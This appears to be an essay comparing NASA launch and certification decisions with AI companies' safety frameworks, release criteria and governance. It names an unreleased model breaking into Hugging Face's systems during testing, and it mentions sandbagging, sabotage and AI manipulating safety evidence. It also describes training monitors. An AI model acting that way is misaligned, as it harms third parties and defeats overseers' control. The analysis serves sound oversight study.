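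NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of control and the financial damage. The investigators also found that the program had spent 41 of the 60 months before the flight within six months of a planned launch date. Although the date kept slipping, the team rarely had time to reassess its work.

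Even the August decision, which looked orderly from outside, followed bitter arguments. Witnesses described yelling in meetings, and one compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". In the weeks before the final vote, some participants felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The vote itself applied the right burden of proof. SpaceQ (2026) quotes findings that overlapping roles had left it unclear who had the authority to decide, and that people saw the leaders of both Boeing and the NASA program as dismissive of dissent.

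NASA still plans to fly Boeing's Starliner capsule. In July 2026, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reported that the agency did not know when it would certify Starliner to carry crews. In September, Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reported that no astronauts would fly on it before 2028 because the safety redesigns would take months or years. The next flight will be an unpiloted test.

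### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA had to decide what to do about a heat shield problem before Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon in over 50 years. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight around the Moon in 2022, the Orion capsule's heat shield had shed charred material in more than 100 places. Engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the shield material and cracked it as the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose and descended again. The shield for Artemis II was already attached to its capsule, and replacing it would have caused a long delay.

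The criterion was whether tests and analysis showed that the existing shield would protect the crew on a different return path. In December 2024 NASA, then led by Bill Nelson, decided that the shield would, and chose a path meant to limit the conditions that had caused the cracking. Isaacman reexamined the decision in January 2026 with outside critics present. One of them, the former astronaut Charles Camarda, remained opposed but had no vote on the readiness board. Isaacman kept the plan. Managers polled "go" at the readiness review in March. Artemis II launched on April 1 with four astronauts and returned them safely on April 10.

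Unlike the managers who accepted foam loss in 2002, NASA had changed something in response to the damage. It also knew this vehicle better than it had known Starliner. According to SpaceQ, NASA officials pointed out in February that the agency owned much of the rocket's design and supervised the subcontractors more directly. Still, one safe return is not enough to tell whether Camarda was wrong about the size of the risk, just as 24 safe landings had not been enough to tell how large the O-ring risk was.

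### What a recorded "no" achieves

In the final poll for NASA's commercial rocket launches, a single "no" stops the countdown. In readiness reviews for crewed flights under the Commercial Crew plan, however, the chair must consider the poll results but makes the final decision. Griffin defended this principle in 2006, saying that "advisors advise" and the Administrator has to decide. Someone must be able to settle disagreements, since on a difficult flight some expert may always have a reasonable objection.

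A "no" vote can move a decision to someone more senior, even if it doesn't stop the launch. Wayne Hale, who managed the Shuttle program in 2006, said the ramps posed too great a risk for a program manager to accept alone. O'Connor said much the same, and Harwood reported that O'Connor voted against the launch to make sure the decision was made at the highest level. Reinartz settled Thiokol's objection in 1986 without telling Aldrich, whereas in 2006 Griffin had to take personal responsibility for the risk and defend his reasoning in public.

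The two officials' notes also recorded why they did not appeal. Scolese's reason depended on the crew being able to shelter at the station. If NASA had lost that option, anyone reading the certificate would have known that his reason no longer held. A go/no-go poll alone would not have recorded the officials' reasons.

However, Griffin had decided in April to keep the old ramps, so by June the objectors were asking him to reverse his own decision. A dissent would normally have led to a second review at a higher level. O'Connor explained that this was unnecessary because Griffin, who would have heard the appeal, was already in the room. That saved time, but nobody new to the question reviewed it.

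The right to dissent also does little good if people are reluctant to use it. Anyone in the Commercial Crew Program could file a formal dissent during the Starliner flight, yet investigators heard that forceful managers had discouraged opposing views. Hale recalled that in the years before Columbia, some people said nothing in the readiness review, then admitted in the hallway afterward that they had not understood why it was safe to fly.

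## Release criteria in AI safety frameworks, and what happens when the evidence is unclear

AI developers began writing release criteria for their most capable models in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that year that companies adopt written policies for keeping the risks of such models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first one, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023 and counts twelve in all. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies have since rewritten their criteria, and Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026.

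### The if-then design

The early policies consisted mainly of promises that if a model reached a capability threshold, the developer would have certain safeguards in place before going further. In a typical example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to protect such models against misuse and protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

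This design is attractive mainly because the strictest safeguards apply only to the models that need them. A company can also start building a safeguard before any of its models is dangerous enough to require it.

It is hard to establish whether the "if" is true. A launch team can read the air temperature from an instrument, but nobody can directly measure whether a novice with an AI model could build a biological weapon. Developers instead test abilities that a novice would need help with. OpenAI's tests, for example, follow five stages of creating a biological threat, from having the idea to releasing the agent, and include questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures.

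A low score is reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's full capabilities. A model may refuse dangerous questions in a test but answer them for someone who has found a way around the refusals. It may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers therefore test versions that rarely refuse and give them good tools. OpenAI still treats each result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may find ways to get more out of it after release.

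### Anthropic's first numbers

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to test its models at least every three months and to keep a sixfold buffer, measured in "effective compute", between its current models and a dangerous level of ability. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure.

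Like NASA's figure of 0.090 inches for the most an O-ring could erode, the buffer was more exact than the knowledge behind it. But people can see when a company breaks a precise rule. Anyone with the dates could tell that the tests were three days late. It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic has met the later requirement to match the effort that potential attackers would make.

Anthropic also relaxed a threshold in 2024. Under its first policy, a model able to survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. The revised policy made this ability a "checkpoint" that led only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while it was still working out the threats, and that it no longer thought this ability at that level needed the stronger safeguards. This is a better reason than Marshall's managers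 had for accepting O-ring erosion, because it concerns how much harm the ability could do, not just the absence of an accident so far. Even so, Anthropic was relaxing a limit on models it wanted to release.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, step by step

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* took effect in April 2025. It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas of ability and describes two thresholds in each.

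| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
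| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

OpenAI first decides whether its framework applies. The framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, and agents for internal use if they substantially advance what AI can do. It also covers changes to an existing model that make the earlier assessment out of date, such as publishing its weights.

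OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed beforehand that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. They put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The scores alone do not determine the decision, because the group uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how reliable the tests are.

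If the model has reached the High capability threshold, OpenAI needs a Safeguards Report before release. For each way the model could lead to severe harm, staff identify the safeguards that would prevent it and assess how well those safeguards work. OpenAI can argue, for instance, that the model will not give malicious users dangerous help, that monitoring will catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It can argue separately that the model will not cause the harm on its own, perhaps because the model lacks the ability or because people and other AI systems oversee its actions. The report also estimates the remaining risk and notes any gaps in the evidence.

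The advisory group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose further safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The framework does not give a number for "sufficiently". Staff are supposed to set a target for how well each safeguard must work, but they choose these targets for each release. The advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Two careful people could therefore agree on every test result but disagree about whether OpenAI should release the model.

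Version 2 did improve on the earlier method for judging safeguards. OpenAI had been repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards added, which it later called a "flawed approach". A model that refuses standard test questions may still comply with a determined attacker's requests, so it makes more sense to test each safeguard by attacking it.

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the revision, argued that these levels had still provided a scale for discussing how dangerous a model was. With only High and Critical, a model that is approaching High gets the same label as a harmless one.

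A more serious gap was that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards it would require at the Critical level, as another essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out. The framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had done so, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. This is a strict default, but it left the details to be settled when a valuable model depended on them. That happened in August 2026, when OpenAI found that a model called Astra might be at the Critical level and announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

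OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains a second set of criteria, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a threshold far below the Preparedness Framework's level of severe harm. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation and most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

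The legal framework also requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. In a similar note on the STS-121 certificate in 2006, the chief engineer based the decision not to appeal on the crew's ability to shelter at the space station.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes tests meant to warn early that a model is approaching one, followed by a broader assessment and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. In April 2026, version 3.1 of its framework added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. The framework requires a documented safety argument before the external release of a model that has reached a relevant critical level.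 For the thresholds concerning AI research, it also requires one before large-scale internal use.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as a biological attack, and works back to what a model would have to contribute. If a model would significantly help someone cause such an outcome, Meta classes it as high risk and does not release it until it has reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable the outcome and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops development. This second threshold is hard to reach because a model does not meet it if people could do the same harm by other means.

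### When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold before using the lighter safeguards. If the company could not show this, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

To meet that burden, Anthropic had to do four things:

- identify the most likely and serious ways that people could misuse the model
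- provide strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- show that skilled researchers with realistic resources could not draw those skills out of it
- forecast whether further training or better techniques would change the results before the next full round of tests

A model was due for full testing when it had four times the effective compute of the last model tested, or after six months of improvements to how people trained and used it.

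Anthropic applied the rule on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, because the model's knowledge of such weapons had improved, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. It therefore released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never used before. It ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

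The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the safeguards, watched for new methods of attack, and tightened its security against theft. Vetted users could get exemptions from the classifiers.

In January 1986, Thiokol's managers supported launching Challenger because their engineers could not prove that the booster joints would fail. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 even though it could not prove that the model was dangerous. This was a much easier choice, because Anthropic had already spent months preparing the safeguards and could still release the model, whereas acting on doubts about the O-rings would have meant not launching Challenger. NASA had a similar advantage in 2024, when it could bring Starliner's astronauts home in another capsule.

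On paper, the policy was stricter when the doubt was about the safeguards themselves. If Anthropic could not show that the safeguards met the ASL-3 standard, it had to restrict the model's use and further training. It could first try temporary measures that gave equal assurance, such as blocking some answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those were not enough, it had to withdraw the model or delete the weights, though it expected this to be rare. For attacks by testers, however, the policy set no pass mark. Testers had to be "highly unlikely" to succeed consistently, and people had to judge what that meant.

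Anthropic also changed the security standard eight days before activating it. The only insiders the earlier version didn't cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. From May 14, the standard excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who had or could request access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come from many users finding a way past the safeguards than from a few employees stealing a model. This argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing months earlier. NASA's rule against waiving mandatory constraints during the terminal count prevents late exceptions of this kind.

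OpenAI has also acted on doubt, though version 2 of its framework does not have a general rule like Anthropic's. If automated test scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the advisory group may conclude that a model is not at High. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI must overcome this or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December 2025 that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. In August 2026, OpenAI began taking precautions over Astra because it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

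The legal framework from May describes this as something OpenAI has done "out of an abundance of caution". OpenAI's practice has therefore been more cautious than its written rules, whereas Marshall's managers were less cautious than theirs when they waived the O-ring constraint. But OpenAI's past behavior does not oblige it to do the same next time, and it could change its practice without having to announce it.

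In February 2026, Anthropic had difficulty applying the rule for doubtful cases to another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling out the capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to the safety argument that crossing the threshold would have required.

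That was a reasonable response, since the report was useful whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It also showed that the if-then design works less well as models improve. A few tests could settle the matter when models were far below every threshold, but tests are least conclusive when a model is close to one, which is also when the answer matters most.

### From fixed levels to Risk Reports

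On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. It dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, because it did not want to stop development alone while less careful competitors continued. It also stopped using fixed levels to define the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, explains that a list of specific controls had proved "overly rigid". The company could not specify which tests would reveal a future danger or which protections would work against it.

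The new policy instead describes what a developer should be able to argue about its models. For the most basic weapons threshold, the developer should make a "strong argument" that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require evidence that people cannot reliably get around the safeguards. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, the argument must also cover well-funded teams.

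A developer that relies heavily on AI systems and gives them access to sensitive assets should also argue that they will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. At first, showing that the systems lack the ability may be enough. Later, the developer will probably need to restrict and monitor them, and provide evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. Once AI can do most AI research, the argument should also account for malicious employees, including the chief executive, and for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

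Anthropic's policy does not define how strong a "strong argument" has to be. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now, it presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry and makes narrower promises of its own. It expects to meet the standards for basic weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee it. For new weapons, it promises only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Anthropic built ASL-3 to withstand non-state attackers, but its recommendation would probably require much stronger security.

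Anthropic publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports cover all its publicly released models and some internal ones. Each report must describe the threats, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also say when it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

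This format has advantages over fixed levels. Unlike NASA's "delta" reviews, each Risk Report covers every released model again. It must also discuss any important departures from the safety practices in the previous report. If NASA had published a similar report in 1985, senior managers would probably have known about the O-ring constraint.

Risk Reports are less effective as a gate on release. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to complete a Capability Report before releasing a model that needed full testing. Risk Reports are published on a schedule, so a model can be released between them. Anthropic partly fills this gap by publishing a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, Anthropic has 30 days after recognizing those risks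 to publish the analysis, and its staff may already be using the model by then. A senior official must still approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, but the policy no longer generally requires the company to treat a model as over the threshold when it is unclear whether the model has crossed it.

Outside review is also limited. Anthropic must obtain it when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. It must also do so when the trust that helps oversee the company asks. In other cases, outside review is a goal rather than a requirement. However, Anthropic must share the full report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

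Anthropic still has one numerical threshold, for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means fitting two years' progress into one. Because progress compounds, if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

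Applying this limit requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, acknowledging that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July version clarifies that a model does not cross this part of the threshold if AI is speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down by as much, because progress might then continue at a steady rate instead of accelerating. But AI systems could be doing much of the research by then, and people might reasonably want stronger controls on them whatever the overall speed.

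The Challenger accident is a good argument for argued reports, because the written launch criteria did not cover the temperature of the joints. A well-written Risk Report might cover a danger nobody foresaw when the company wrote its policy. But people can usually find an argument for what they already want to do, and NASA's reviewers accepted technical arguments for flying with damaged O-rings.

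Anthropic's reasons for abandoning fixed lists are convincing, but they are weaker reasons for dropping the rule for doubtful cases. The company could have kept its promise to treat a model as dangerous when it could not show otherwise, while remaining flexible about the safeguards. It would have had somewhat less freedom to release models, but employees and outsiders would have known what to expect when the evidence was unclear.

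### Measurable limits and judgments

The table compares the numbers in three of these policies with how they treat doubt and which stages of a model's life they cover.

| Policy | Numbers fixed in advance | If it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months | Treat the model as over the threshold | Training, internal use and release |
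| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Indicative test scores | More tests if the advisory group wants them, and no general default | Release at High, with security controls earlier and some limits on internal use; development at Critical |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risk Reports every three to six months; figures for automated research | Explain the company's view in a Risk Report | Release and some internal use, with pauses in development required only in certain competitive situations |

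Most of these numbers determine when a company must test a model, examine it more closely or publish something. They seldom determine whether the company can release the model, whereas a hard launch commit criterion determines whether a rocket can launch. OpenAI's indicative scores are more like NASA's advisory criteria.

The frameworks therefore resemble spacecraft certification more than launch-day checks. Certification also relies on expert judgment of incomplete tests. But engineers can often test a rocket part against a physical requirement, such as the pressure it must withstand, while AI developers still disagree about what to measure.

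### Gates on training

OpenAI's framework mostly applied to models approaching release. At the High level, it required security controls during development, and safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use of a model with strong cyber abilities. Only Critical models needed full safeguards during development. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was stricter about training. If a new model in training matched one that required ASL-3 security, and that security was not in place, Anthropic had to pause training.

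A gate before release can come too late. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this incident and the early evidence about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training.

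OpenAI then required monitoring of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks, for all models at or above a certain level of ability. The monitor checks the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. It adds about 20 percent to the computing cost, a substantial increase that helps explain why a company might prefer to monitor only the models it already believes to be dangerous.

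In September OpenAI went further and proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those already used in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges as models improve.

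Under the guidelines, as the Chinese journalist 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, each with a veto, then consider the safety case. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. The company was still putting these guidelines into practice internally and expected to revise them.

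One rule in the guidelines closely resembles a launch commit criterion. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. Staff do not first have to agree on how dangerous the model is or prove that anything has gone wrong. The rule works only if the monitor detects the misbehavior, and the guidelines call for monitors that reliably catch known kinds of misbehavior.

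## Who can stop the release of an AI model

Very few people at an AI company can stop the release of a model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive decides, alone or with one other officer, and most of the people who review a model can only advise. By contrast, when NASA launches a spacecraft on a commercial rocket, anyone in the final poll can stop the countdown. Governments gained some power over AI releases in 2026, but they have mostly been able to use it only after a model is on the market.

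### OpenAI

If a tester at OpenAI finds that a model's safeguards are too weak, the finding goes into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend holding the model back. The recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone they have designated. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that person can accept the remaining risk and release the model anyway.

The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership decides who gets another term. The chief executive can decide without the group, because the framework does not let it "filibuster", or hold up a release by withholding its advice. This rule covers ordinary releases too, although the framework already has a fast-track procedure for urgent risks, when a company may need to act quickly.

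In 2006 the public knew that NASA's Administrator had overruled two "no-go" votes. A similar disagreement at OpenAI could stay inside the company, because OpenAI does not promise to tell the public when the group has advised against a major release. It does promise to document the group's recommendations, give employees a summary on request, and publish its own reasons for major releases.

The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework does not require the company to wait for the committee before a release, so the directors may have to notice a problem and step in themselves. Unlike a launch team, a company can withdraw a model after release if it runs on the company's own servers, though this would not undo any harm the model had already caused.

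OpenAI's guidelines for training runs are closer to the NASA poll because they give each senior reviewer a veto, but they cover only whether training may continue.

### Anthropic

At Anthropic, staff with relevant expertise assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it.

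The officer's duties include approving relevant development and release decisions, so the officer can presumably block a release by withholding approval. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it in doubtful cases, and receives reports of violations. Because the officer is one of the two people who make these decisions, it is difficult for the officer to also be an independent check on them.

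The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, learn of the decision after the two executives have approved the report. Usually neither body has to agree. Under an earlier version of the policy, 2.2, the company sent such decisions to both bodies before going ahead, according to a comparison of safety frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Learning of a decision beforehand gave them a better chance to object in time.

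The board and the trust do have a veto when marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, because both must then approve the Risk Report. Marginal risk is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. This is a good place for a veto, because any company in a race can make that argument, and its executives have the most reason to believe it. But someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and questions of interpretation normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

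The trust has some indirect influence too. It can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy.

| Decision | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI release | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, by reversing the decision |
| Anthropic release | Internal experts and colleagues, sometimes outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board or the trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
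| NASA launch on a commercial rocket | Engineers and range staff | Launch Manager, once everyone polled has answered "Go" | Anyone in the final poll |
| NASA crewed flight on a commercial spacecraft | Ten board members | Chair of the readiness review | More senior officials, if someone appeals |

### Amazon, Google DeepMind and others

If an Amazon model exceeds one of the company's thresholds for dangerous ability, the testing team must report this to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers and the senior vice president for the team that built the model (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The vice president probably wants to release the model, so it matters that the security officer and the lawyers receive the same report. NASA had no such arrangement for the O-ring constraint, which never got beyond Marshall. But Amazon's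 reporting rule does not itself give any of the recipients a veto.

Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who might review the company's response to a dangerous model. Version 2.0 named three internal councils. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", so an employee reading it could not tell who would hear an objection.

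At Meta, a leadership team can approve a release, require more tests or halt it, but the Future of Life Institute could not tell who was on the team. The institute also found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had not explained how it decides whether to release a model. xAI's framework says that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks identified in testing.

Two companies with less advanced models keep the release decision further from the people who sell the product. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board of its chief responsible AI officer, its heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and its top lawyer. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves the final decision to its board of directors or a risk committee. Companies under less pressure to release the world's best model may find such arrangements easier to promise.

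### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the frameworks of twelve companies using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. For each criterion, a researcher scored each company from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. Two other researchers then checked all the scores for consistency.

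One criterion asked whether the framework set out how the company makes go/no-go decisions, including who decides and on what basis.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Go/no-go decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 75% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | At least 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% |
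| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | At least 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | At least 50% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | At least 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% |

The companies' frameworks documented go/no-go decisions better than any other part of decision-making. The companies scored much lower on whether anyone could challenge those decisions. None scored above 50 percent on this, and seven scored 10 percent or less. Eight had no senior executive dedicated to risk, and nine scored 10 percent or less on having a board committee that oversees risk.

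A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have reached 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. The gap was smaller for risk analysis, where a company matching the best scores would have reached only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet, whereas banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk officers and audit committees. If so, the companies could improve their governance without waiting for better ways to measure risk.

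The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation that its framework had led people to expect. The study also gave credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. OpenAI scored 90 percent for its advisory group, even though leadership appoints the group and can bypass it. The study disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

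### Protection for people who object

Employees are unlikely to use a right to object if they expect to lose their jobs for it. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. The company promises to investigate reports and to protect the people who make them from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a serious safety risk.

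Anthropic has also promised not to use contracts that stop current or former employees from publicly criticizing its safety practices. But these protections cover breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks a release follows the policy but is still too dangerous has no equivalent of NASA's formal dissent, which a senior manager must hear and answer. The nearest thing is the chance to comment on a draft Risk Report.

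Under its framework, OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations and promises to investigate them. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 25 percent for this because it did not commit the company to protecting those employees from retaliation. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90 percent.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

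The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researchers had communicated with the evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what rules applied to it. A company must be able to protect secrets, including ones that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But the firings could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who are unsure what counts as sensitive will find it safer to say nothing. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help, whoever was at fault in October.

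A presidential commission and members of Congress backed the Thiokol engineers who spoke out after Challenger, but AI researchers who talk to a private evaluator do not have that kind of support.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Within six weeks of the firings, both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they were giving outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, said that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

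In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

This is progress, because Stelling and colleagues had found that none of the twelve frameworks promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Redactions matter less if readers can see where they are and the evaluator can say whether they hide anything important. Delays could matter more, because a warning about a model does much less good if it comes out after the release.

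Agreements with AI evaluators such as METR cover access and publication but give the evaluators no vote on a release. Charles Camarda similarly had no vote on the Artemis II flight, which he opposed. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change what it does. Without a vote, an AI evaluator can still affect a decision by giving employees, directors or regulators a reason to intervene.

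The outside reviews that Anthropic's policy provides for may also come too late, because the company may have acted on a Risk Report before reviewers comment on it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic has said it will try to have reviewers finish before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may eventually require this.

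### European and state law

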